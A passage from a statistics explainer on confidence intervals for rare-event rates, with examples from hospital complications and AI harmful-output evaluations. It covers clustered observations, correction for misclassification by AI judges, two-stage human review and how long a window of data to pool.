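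For rare events, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals differ less in practice than one might expect from the debate over them. With three events, the upper limit is 8.82 expected events for Wilson and 8.77 for Clopper-Pearson, so Clopper-Pearson's is slightly lower even though the method is criticized as wasteful. The two differ mainly at the lower end, where Wilson's limit is 1.02 and Clopper-Pearson's is 0.62. Someone who only needs to know how high the rate could be can therefore use Clopper-Pearson and get its coverage guarantee without a higher limit than Wilson's. Clopper-Pearson's upper limit is about 9% higher than that of Jeffreys, which is 8.01.

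The recommendation to use the Agresti-Coull interval for samples above 40 also suits rare events poorly. Brown and colleagues based that recommendation on simplicity and on how the methods compare across all rates from 0 to 1. In *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that the Agresti-Coull interval was the longest of the approximate intervals they compared. In the example of 3 events in 3,000, it is even longer than the Clopper-Pearson interval.

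### When the choice of method stops mattering

McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, compared the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals for true rates from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a million. They argue that much of the Wald interval's bad reputation comes from samples too small to give a useful estimate by any method. A planner who asks for a margin of 4 percentage points at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 will calculate a sample size of three, which gives the Wald interval a coverage of 0.3%. If the planner instead fixes the relative margin, which is the margin as a percentage of the true rate, the sample grows as the rate falls, and coverage hardly depends on the rate. With a relative margin of 50%, Wald coverage is about 93% and the other methods perform similarly. Wald coverage drops to about 90% with a relative margin of 75%. McGrath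 and Burke recommend planning for relative margins between 10% and 50%.

The Wilson interval did best in the comparison. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs at least 7,500 observations to keep coverage between 93% and 97% and the margin of error no larger than 75% of the true rate. Agresti-Coull needs 12,000, Clopper-Pearson 17,000 and Wald 28,000. Clopper-Pearson does poorly partly because coverage above 97% counts as a failure, a criterion its defenders would not accept.

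McGrath and Burke also report that Clopper-Pearson needs samples about 40% larger than the other methods for a relative margin of 40%, for example 34,000 observations instead of 24,000 to 26,000 at a rate of 1 in 1,000. This seems to overstate the difference. With 34 events, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 40% above the estimate, but half the interval's width is only 35% of the estimate. If the margin is measured as half the width, as it is for the other methods, Clopper-Pearson needs about 27 events, roughly 10% more than Wilson.

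Their conclusion holds only where there are enough events. A relative margin of 50% requires about 15 events, so the similarity between methods is little evidence of how they compare in a subgroup with three events or none. The overall coverage also doesn't show the direction of the errors. With 15 expected events, the Wald interval misses the true rate in 8% of samples, lying entirely below it in 7% and entirely above it in 1%. For an analyst worried about underestimating a risk, the 7% matters most, and it is nearly three times the 2.5% expected.

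### Simulations of AI evaluations

Researchers who test AI models often report Wald intervals, which they justify by the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this practice on simulated evaluations of large language models. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed data many times, also contained the true rate too rarely. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the nominal coverage, while Clopper-Pearson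 intervals were too wide.

These results are averages over all possible rates, and only about 1% of the simulated rates would be below 1%. The Wald interval does much worse at such low rates. With 100 questions and a true rate of 1%, its coverage is 63%. For rare outcomes, the number of examples is a poor guide to whether the normal approximation is adequate. Bowyer and colleagues consider it adequate for evaluations with thousands of examples, but with 3,000 examples and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the Wald interval's coverage is only 80%.

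In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) reached similar conclusions from a larger comparison with somewhat rarer events. Arawjo tested interval methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing small AI evaluations, using simulations with 12 success rates between 2% and 98% and up to 100 items.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
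|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.183 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

The first two methods, Wald and bootstrap, have their worst coverage at a true rate of 2% with ten items, because 82% of such samples contain no event. In those samples, the Wald interval is a single point at zero, and so is the bootstrap interval, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. Both intervals then miss the true rate, so their coverage cannot exceed about 18%.

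Arawjo also repeated the comparison on small samples drawn from real benchmark results, where average coverage was 90.6% for Wald, 95.8% for Wilson, 95.6% for Jeffreys and 97.5% for Clopper-Pearson. The package uses Wilson by default, which Arawjo preferred because the other defaults are mostly not Bayesian. Jeffreys did slightly better in the simulations on a score that combines an interval's width with a penalty for missing the true value (0.239, against 0.244 for Wilson and 0.248 for Clopper-Pearson, where lower is better). No simulation used a rate below 2%, so the comparison supports avoiding the Wald interval and the bootstrap but doesn't show which of the other methods is best for events with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

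### The upper limit when no event occurs

When no events are observed in *n* opportunities, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/*n* for the event rate. This is a one-sided 95% limit, which allows the full 5% error at the upper end. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is higher, at 3.69/*n*. For 3,000 opportunities, the two limits are 0.100% and 0.123%.

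Using a one-sided limit only when the count is zero can reduce coverage below 95%, even though a lower limit of zero cannot be wrong. This is because the confidence level applies to the whole procedure, including what the analyst would have done with other counts. Suppose an analyst reports 3/*n* after zero events and the two-sided exact interval otherwise. If the true expected number of events is just over three, the upper limit falls below the true rate in the 5% of samples with no events, and the interval lies entirely above it in another 1.2%. Coverage is then slightly below 94%. An analyst who wants only an upper limit can avoid this by using one-sided limits for every count.

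In a Bayesian analysis the limit depends on the prior, and with no events the prior has an unusually large influence. These are the upper limits for 0 events in 3,000:

| Method or prior | One-sided 95% limit | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.100% | 0.123% |
| Wilson | 0.090% | 0.128% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 0.100% | 0.123% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½) | 0.064% | 0.084% |
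| Gamma prior with shape 1 and a mean of 1 in 10,000 | 0.023% | 0.028% |

Under the uniform prior, all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the resulting limits are almost the same as the exact ones. The Jeffreys prior lowers the one-sided limit by more than a third. Statisticians describe both priors as uninformative, but they differ greatly for very low rates. The prior probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 is 0.01% under the uniform prior and 0.64% under the Jeffreys prior. When there are many events, this difference has little effect on the limits.

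The Jeffreys upper limit is lower, but at some true rates its coverage falls below 95%. When no events are observed, the limit corresponds to 1.92 expected events, so it is too low if the true expected number is slightly higher. In that case, almost 15% of samples will have no events, about three times the nominal 5% error rate. Averaged over the prior, coverage is still 95%, because at some other true rates the limit is never too low. But that average over hypothetical rates is of little use to a regulator concerned with one product.

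The gamma prior in the last row expresses a belief that the rate is probably around 1 in 10,000 or lower. It reduces the limit as much as 10,000 further trials without an event would. That may be reasonable if the belief rests on good evidence, such as records of a closely related product. But only 3,000 of the 13,000 trials behind the limit took place, so readers also need to see the limit under the uniform prior. Priors estimated from other groups work the same way, except that the data determine their weight.

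### Choosing a method

Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are the best general choices for a rate published with both limits. The Wilson formula fits in a spreadsheet cell. The Jeffreys interval divides its errors more evenly between the two ends, which helps if readers may look at only one limit. Brown and colleagues note that its one-sided limits are more accurate in this respect than those of Wilson or Wald.

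A one-sided exact limit is the right choice for claiming that a rate is below some value, because people relying on the claim could be harmed if the limit's coverage falls short. The exact method is also safer for claiming that a rate is at least some value. After one event in 3,000, the lower end of the two-sided interval is 0.006% with Wilson and 0.001% with Clopper-Pearson, and a single event is weak evidence that the rate is at least 0.006%. The exact Poisson interval suits counts per unit of time and events that can happen repeatedly to the same person, and the Fay-Feuer interval extends it to age-adjusted rates.

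You can look up the confidence limits for any rare event from the count alone. The table below gives them as expected numbers of events, and dividing by the number of opportunities converts them to rates.

| Events observed | Exact Poisson, 95% | Wilson, 95% | Jeffreys, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 3.84 | 0 to 2.51 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.18 to 5.66 | 0.11 to 4.67 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 0.55 to 7.29 | 0.42 to 6.42 |
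| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 1.02 to 8.82 | 0.84 to 8.01 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 2.14 to 11.71 | 1.91 to 10.96 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 5.43 to 18.41 | 5.14 to 17.74 |
| 20 | 12.22 to 30.89 | 12.95 to 30.89 | 12.61 to 30.28 |

If a model gives 2 harmful replies to 500 requests in one language, the exact interval runs from 0.05% to 1.44%. With 2 harmful replies to 50,000 requests, both limits are about a hundredth as large.

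The Wald interval remains useful for planning a sample size, because its formula is simple and the planned number of events is usually large. It is also acceptable for reporting once there are about 100 events. Like all the other methods, it assumes independent observations, so it is too narrow when events come in clusters.

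## What happens when observations are related or events are misclassified?

The interval formulas assume that observations are independent and that every recorded event really happened. But observations aren't independent when patients in one hospital share surgeons and infections, when one user's conversations tend to cover the same topics, or when an AI model's replies all answer the same prompt. Judges also misclassify some cases, which can shift the estimated rate of a rare event by a factor of ten.

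### The design effect

Suppose a sample consists of clusters, such as hospitals, users or prompts, with *m* observations in each. Let ρ be the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. It is 0 if one outcome doesn't help to predict another and 1 if all outcomes in a cluster are the same. If a single observation has variance σ², the total of one cluster has variance

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

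Independent observations would give only *m*σ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size.

If 100 prompts each have 50 sampled replies, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 5,000 replies therefore give about as much information as 196 independent ones. Sampling more replies to the same prompts hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.5 = 200. Two replies per prompt already give an effective sample size of about 133.

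A weak correlation also matters if the clusters are large. With 50 hospitals, 1,000 patients in each and a within-hospital correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 11, so the 50,000 patients provide about as much information as 4,500 independent patients.

Related observations from AI models are often substantially correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between replies to the same prompt. With 20 replies per prompt, its 2,400 replies gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. That implies a design effect of about 9, so the questions gave as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

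Whether the correction applies depends on what the rate describes. If the 100 prompts are a sample of what users might send, the small number of prompts limits precision. If they are the only prompts of interest, the tester has all the clusters, so more replies keep improving the estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) draws the same distinction between a text classifier for new people and one for people already in the data. *Who Gets Named* also omits the correction when it compares models on the same prompts, because sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise.

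A published count is hard to interpret without its unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a document from the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. Readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience, because the document doesn't count the harmful replies. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI developers, and none gave the information readers would need about related replies. Kaur also points out that a hundred messages from an expert to a model make up one trial when each message is adapted to the last reply.

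### When a few clusters hold most of the events

Suppose one prompt in 500 draws a harmful reply half the time and the other 499 never do. The overall rate is 0.1%, and the correlation within prompts is again 0.5. If a tester picks 100 prompts at random and collects 50 replies to each, there is an 82% chance that the sample includes no dangerous prompts. All 5,000 replies are then harmless, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06%, which is below the true rate. Another 16% of samples include exactly one dangerous prompt, which produces about 25 harmful replies, so the estimated rate is 0.5%, five times too high. An interval that treats the replies as independent will almost always miss the true rate.

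The usual repair is a cluster-robust standard error, which Miller recommends for AI evaluations. It uses the total for each cluster and makes no assumption about the correlation inside it. Let cluster *c* have *D_c* events in *m_c* observations, and let *p̂* be the overall rate in *n* observations. The standard error is

(1/*n*) × √(sum over clusters of (*D_c* − *m_c* *p̂*)²)

In the example, the correct standard error is 0.23%. The formula gives zero for the 82% of samples with no events and about 0.5% for those with one dangerous prompt. The squares of these estimates average to the correct squared value, but the estimate is wrong in nearly every sample.

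The 30 harmful replies from 12 conversations show the same problem in a milder form. For rare events, the formula gives a relative standard error of approximately the square root of the sum of the *D_c*², divided by the total number of events. If the 30 replies were independent, the relative standard error would be 18%. If they were spread evenly over the 12 conversations, it would be 29%, the same as for 12 independent events. If one conversation had 19 of them and the other 11 had one each, it would be 64%, and that one conversation would account for 97% of the estimated variance. If that conversation had happened a week later, the data would have shown 11 events with a relative standard error of 30%, so the estimate would have been much lower and looked much more certain.

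### What cluster methods can repair

A common rule of thumb is to have about 50 clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, attributes this rule to the economists Cameron and Miller, who showed that cluster-robust variance estimates are too small when there are few clusters. According to *GYROval*, tests with a nominal 5% error rate have a real error rate of 8% to 12% with only 11 to 20 clusters. For rare events, even 50 may be far too few. The example above had 100 prompts and usually no events, so the number of clusters with at least one event is a better guide. The problem is worse in small subgroups, where 2,000 conversations in one language may come from only 40 users.

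The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recomputes the rate each time. This preserves the correlation within clusters, but the resamples can't include a dangerous prompt that is missing from the original sample.

Anglin compared these methods in simulations of a classifier that was right 90% of the time, with samples of 5 to 50 people and a correlation of about 0.1 between texts by the same person. With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and with fewer than 20 people it stayed below 90%. Two other methods did well, including a hierarchical bootstrap that adds an imaginary person with one success and one failure, then resamples people and the texts within each person. Its coverage was 94.7% with 20 people, though its intervals were too wide when there were only three texts per person.

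The other method uses the effective sample size in the Agresti-Coull or Wilson formula, after reducing it further to allow for the small number of people. With 20 people, 30 texts each and a design effect of 3.9, the 600 texts have an effective sample size of 154. Multiplying this by (1.96/2.09)² reduces it to 135, where 2.09 replaces 1.96 because 20 clusters give only a rough estimate of the variance. In simulations, this further reduction raised Agresti-Coull coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%. But the simulated error rate was 10%, so most samples contained many errors.

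For rarer events Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in a binomial formula is only an approximation. In the example of 100 prompts, 196 independent replies would contain no harmful one 82% of the time, which happens to be correct for a few dangerous prompts among many safe ones. If the prompts' rates instead followed a beta distribution with the same average and the same correlation, the chance would be 64%. Two populations with the same design effect can therefore have quite different chances of a clean result. (With 5,000 truly independent replies it would be 0.7%.)

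Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian version on simulated evaluations of up to 100 questions in related groups. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size, and cluster-robust intervals were too narrow. The test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same model and priors it assumes. When there are no events, the data provide almost no information about the correlation, so the result depends largely on the prior.

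A safer option is to count each cluster as a single trial. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of AI models that develop harmful behaviour, does something similar by averaging over all replies to a prompt and its paraphrases before calculating error. If 100 random prompts draw no harmful replies in 50 attempts each, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the share of prompts that would draw at least one in 50 attempts. The rate per reply can't be higher than that share, so 3% is an upper limit for it too. This is fifty times the limit from treating the replies as independent, and only adding prompts can lower it much.

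### How misclassification swamps a rare event

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real events that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the judge flags real events at a rate of *p* × sensitivity and non-events at a rate of (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity), so

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

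Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. On average, 100,000 outputs divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged outputs are harmful. With this judge, a model that produced no harmful outputs would still have an observed rate of 1%. The observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 9%, and too low above that.

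Misclassification also distorts comparisons between subgroups. If the true rate in one language were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the observed rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. If the true rate stayed at 0.1% but the judge's specificity in that language fell from 99% to 98.9%, the observed rate would rise to 1.19%. Collecting enough outputs would make this second difference statistically significant, even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

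### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate. Collecting the terms with *p* gives

observed rate = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. In the example, the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.1%. It only makes sense if the judge flags real events more often than non-events, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly.

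The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge would flag 109 on average, but the count would fall below 100 by chance about 18% of the time, making the estimate negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. This is sensible for one group, but averaging many of these estimates gives too high a rate, because the replacement raises the negative estimates without lowering any others.

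Uncertainty about the specificity is usually the bigger problem. Suppose researchers estimate it from 1,000 outputs that humans have labelled harmless, and the judge flags ten of them. The corrected rate is 0.1%, but it would be 0.32% if the judge had flagged eight and −0.13% if it had flagged twelve. The 95% interval for a count of ten is 4.8 to 18.4, so 1,000 labels are too few to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from zero or from 0.6%.

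If the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would inflate the observed rate by about a tenth, which many users could accept. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, the rule of three requires 3/0.0001 = 30,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms. Passing this test would take a far better judge than the one in the example, which would flag about 300 of those outputs.

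The human labels also have to be correct. A random set of 30,000 outputs would contain about 30 harmful ones. If the human labellers miss three of these, the judge will probably flag two or three of the missed outputs, and those correct flags will be counted as false alarms.

### Correcting rates scored by AI judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turned the Rogan-Gladen correction into a procedure for AI evaluations. A judge scores a large test set, and humans label a smaller calibration set from which the researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The variance of the corrected rate, with *q* for the observed rate, is approximately

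[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the size of the test set, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled negatives and positives. When *p* is small, the factor *p*² makes the uncertainty about sensitivity contribute almost nothing, but the uncertainty about specificity still contributes in full. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labelling effort. Under this rule, the judge in the example would need about 29 labelled harmless outputs for every harmful one.

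They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Intervals from the uncorrected scores almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbots had given the better answer, and compared its verdicts with the votes of human users. Across six chatbots, coverage of the corrected intervals was 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The simulation also tested no rates between 0 and 5%.

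Lee and colleagues also compared the corrected estimate with one that uses the human labels alone. With an unlimited test set and a judge that is right 90% of the time on both classes, the corrected estimate has lower variance only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At 99% accuracy, the range is about 1% to 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons was good enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

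For rare harms, by the same formula, estimating the rate directly from human labels takes far fewer labels than correcting a judge's results. To estimate a true rate of 0.1% to within 20%, a researcher using the judge with 99% specificity would need about 1.2 million labelled harmless outputs, even if the judge's sensitivity were known perfectly. Human labels on about 96,000 random outputs would give the same precision without a judge. The correction would need fewer labels only if the judge's false-positive rate were below about 0.07%, which is less than the rate of harm itself.

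*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same two kinds of data differently. It starts from the rate of harm in a random sample labelled by humans and adjusts it for how typical the sample is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is close to zero for a poor judge, so in large samples the method does no worse than the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such protection, and its interval can become very wide when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. But Lee and colleagues showed that its calibration set may contain a different share of harmful outputs from the test set, so researchers can collect extra harmful examples. They can also reuse the set for other models if the judge's error rates stay the same. Standard prediction-powered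 inference needs a random sample from the outputs under study.

Arawjo built prediction-powered corrections into the evalstats package to discourage researchers from running statistical tests on raw judge scores. Researchers often justify this by reporting that the judge agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, tests on the raw scores of a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect) still produced false findings about 37% of the time instead of 5%.

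Arawjo also gives a real example using 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.47). The average of six AI judges agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.66, conventionally considered substantial, but a test on the judges' scores found a significant difference (*p* = 0.0002). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

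The gain from adding a judge depends on *R*², the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels. With *L* human labels among *N* outputs, the effective number of labels is

*L* / (1 − *R*² × (1 − *L*/*N*))

Arawjo recommends an *R*² of at least 0.4, which makes a set of human labels about as informative as one and a half times as many, and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. When events are rare, a judge can be right almost all the time and still fall below 0.2. The judge in the example is correct on 99% of outputs, but its *R*² is only 0.07 because most of its flags are false alarms. It would make 10,000 human labels as informative as about 10,800.

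Repeated ratings from the same AI judge can't replace human labels, because a judge that misclassifies an output will usually misclassify it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models rate each item of a benchmark ten times. A single model's ratings of the same item had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

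*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for both misclassification and clustering. It used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper made the same point. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 others. To get an interval, the study resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity each time. This works as long as the calibration set contains some errors. If the judge had made no false alarms among the 94, every redrawn specificity would have been 100%, and the interval would have ignored the uncertainty about it. The correction also assumes that error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviewers are the same for pairs of human reviewers. Similarly, when estimating rates of harmful outputs, specificity measured on ordinary requests may not hold for a subgroup full of borderline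 ones.

### Two-stage review

In a two-stage review the judge scores every output, and humans then check all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. The estimated number of harmful outputs is

harmful among the flagged + (number not flagged) × (share harmful in the sample)

With the judge from the table, humans would check 1,089 flagged outputs and confirm 90. Suppose they also check 5,000 of the 98,911 others. The judge missed ten events, and the sample has a 60% chance of containing none of them; otherwise, it will most likely contain one. If it contains none, the estimate for the 100,000 outputs is 90, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 59 missed events. If it contains one, that output represents about 20 in the unflagged group, and the estimate is 110.

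Over many repetitions, these 6,089 checks give about the same relative standard error, 17%, as checking 35,000 random outputs. Humans remove the false alarms, so these no longer bias the result and only add reviewing time. It therefore makes sense to set the judge to flag more readily, because reviewers are certain to see every harmful output it flags.

Nobody knows what the judge misses without checking a sample of unflagged outputs, though this step is easy to skip because it finds so little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored customer-service agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing. If a judge with 20% sensitivity flags nothing in 3,000 outputs, the upper limit on the event rate is 0.1%/0.2 = 0.5% instead of 0.1%. The paper treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations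 because it measured sensitivity per kind of defect, while the judge's rate is per turn of conversation.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter most in that same sample. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless outputs harmful, they add about ten false events among the flagged outputs. They add 50 in the sample, where each event represents 20 outputs, so the estimated rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, as high as the judge's uncorrected rate. Having a second, independent reviewer check every apparent harm in the sample prevents most of this increase and requires about 50 extra checks.

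## How far back in time should data be pooled?

A small subgroup may produce only a few events a month. Often the only way to get more is to pool over time, which means adding up the events and observations from several periods and computing one rate. The drawback is that the underlying rate may have changed over those periods.

### The average over a period and the current rate

Whether drift in the underlying rate is a problem depends on how the estimate will be used. An insurer settling claims from the last five years needs the average rate over those years, which the pooled rate estimates without bias even if the underlying rate changed. A patient deciding whether to have an operation next week needs the current rate, and including older data may bias the estimate of it.

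*Using the American Community Survey* (2007), the National Research Council's review of a large US Census Bureau household survey, gives the example of an area with a five-year poverty rate of 10%. The pooled figure would be the same whether poverty stayed at 10%, rose steadily from 7% to 13%, or fell steadily from 13% to 7%. According to the review, an estimate for the latest year is the most useful for most purposes, provided the data allow enough precision.

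### Trading chance error against bias

Suppose each period has *n* observations, the current rate is *p*, and the rate has been falling by *d* per period. One period ago it was *p* + *d*, two periods ago *p* + 2*d*, and so on. The average over the last *k* periods is *p* + *d*(*k* − 1)/2, so as an estimate of the current rate the pooled rate has a bias of *d*(*k* − 1)/2. Its variance is about *p*/(*kn*). The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the current rate, is the variance plus the square of the bias:

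mean squared error ≈ *p*/(*kn*) + *d*²(*k* − 1)²/4

Adding periods shrinks the first term and increases the second. The best window is where the two effects balance, which calculus finds by setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero:

−*p*/(*k*²*n*) + *d*²(*k* − 1)/2 = 0

*k*²(*k* − 1) = 2*p*/(*nd*²)

Suppose a hospital performs 2,000 procedures a month. The current complication rate is 0.2%, and it has been falling by 0.01 percentage points a month. The right-hand side is then 2 × 0.002 / (2,000 × 0.0001²) = 200, and *k* is about 6.

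| Months pooled | Expected events | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 27 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 61 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| 24 | 151 | 0.026 | 0.115 | 0.118 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The standard errors in the table use the average rate in each window, which is slightly above *p* because earlier months had more complications. Pooling six months of data halves the typical error of a single month, but pooling two years gives a larger error than using one month alone. Any window from four to nine months has a typical error within 10% of the minimum, so the exact length matters little in that range.

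The confidence interval does not account for this bias. With 24 months of data, the hospital would report a rate of around 0.315%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.27% to 0.37%. This interval suits the two-year average, but an exact 95% interval from 24 months of data would contain the current rate less than 1% of the time. That share would be 57% with 12 months of data and 92% with six.

The formula is easier to apply in terms of the expected number of events per period, *E* = *np*, and the drift as a share of the current rate, δ = *d*/*p*:

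*k*²(*k* − 1) = 2/(*E*δ²)

In the example, *E* is 4 and δ is 5%. A subgroup with a tenth of the patients and the same drift would have 0.4 expected events a month, and its best window would be 13 months. With ten times as many patients as in the example, the best window would be three months. The best length therefore changes much less than the amount of data, and pooling more months can't make up for a subgroup's small size. Even with its best window, the smaller subgroup, which has 200 procedures a month, has a typical error of 0.12 points on a rate of 0.2%.

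### When nobody knows the drift

The calculation requires *d*, which analysts rarely know and can't estimate reliably from the sparse data. If the hospital fitted a straight line to its last twelve monthly rates, the estimated monthly fall would have a standard error of 0.009 points, almost as large as the true fall of 0.01, so a test would usually fail to detect the drift. Reducing the standard error to 0.004 would take two years of data.

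What the analyst can do is run the calculation over a range of plausible values. A larger group that includes the subgroup can suggest the range, since its trend is easier to see. The National Research Council similarly advises people who use five-year figures for a small area to look at the yearly figures for a larger area around it. For the hospital, with a current rate of 0.2%, the typical errors in percentage points are:

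| Monthly fall in the rate | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 0.005 points | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 points | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.118 |
| 0.02 points | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.116 | 0.232 |

Among these windows, three months has the smallest worst-case error, at 0.064 points. If all four drift values are equally likely, six months has the smallest mean squared error on average. Two years is a good choice only for someone who is almost sure the rate is stable.

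Breidt (2007), in *Alternatives to the Multiyear Period Estimation Strategy for the American Community Survey*, compared methods by the same two criteria, worst-case and average error. If the drift could be arbitrarily large, any method that uses old data could have arbitrarily large error, so the best choice by the worst-case criterion is to use the latest year alone. Breidt considers this extremely conservative and prefers to average the error over plausible amounts of drift. A plain five-year average is almost never the best estimate of the current level by that criterion. Under Breidt's main model, equal weights are best only if the analyst is certain that the true value does not change.

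That model lets the rate wander, with each yearly change independent of the last. Wandering does less damage than a steady trend because some of the changes cancel out. If monthly changes have a standard deviation of τ, a change increases the error in proportion to the share of the window that lies before it, and the mean squared error is

*p*/(*kn*) + τ²(*k* − 1)(2*k* − 1)/(6*k*)

If the hospital's rate moves in random monthly steps of 0.01 points instead of falling steadily by 0.01 a month, the best window is 17 months. A 24-month window has a typical error of 0.034 points, compared with 0.118 under the steady fall. The choice of window therefore depends as much on the likely direction of the changes as on their size.

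Neither formula applies to a sudden change with a known date, such as the introduction of a new surgical technique or an update to an AI model. The safest window then starts at the change. Seasons can also affect the choice of window. If complications are more common in winter, a six-month window will give a rate that is too high in spring and too low in autumn, so a full year may be better even though the calculation favours six months.

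It is best to choose the pooling window before seeing the rates. A hospital that tries windows of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and reports the lowest rate will usually understate its risk, and the confidence interval will not account for how the window was chosen.

### Fixed windows, moving averages and declining weights

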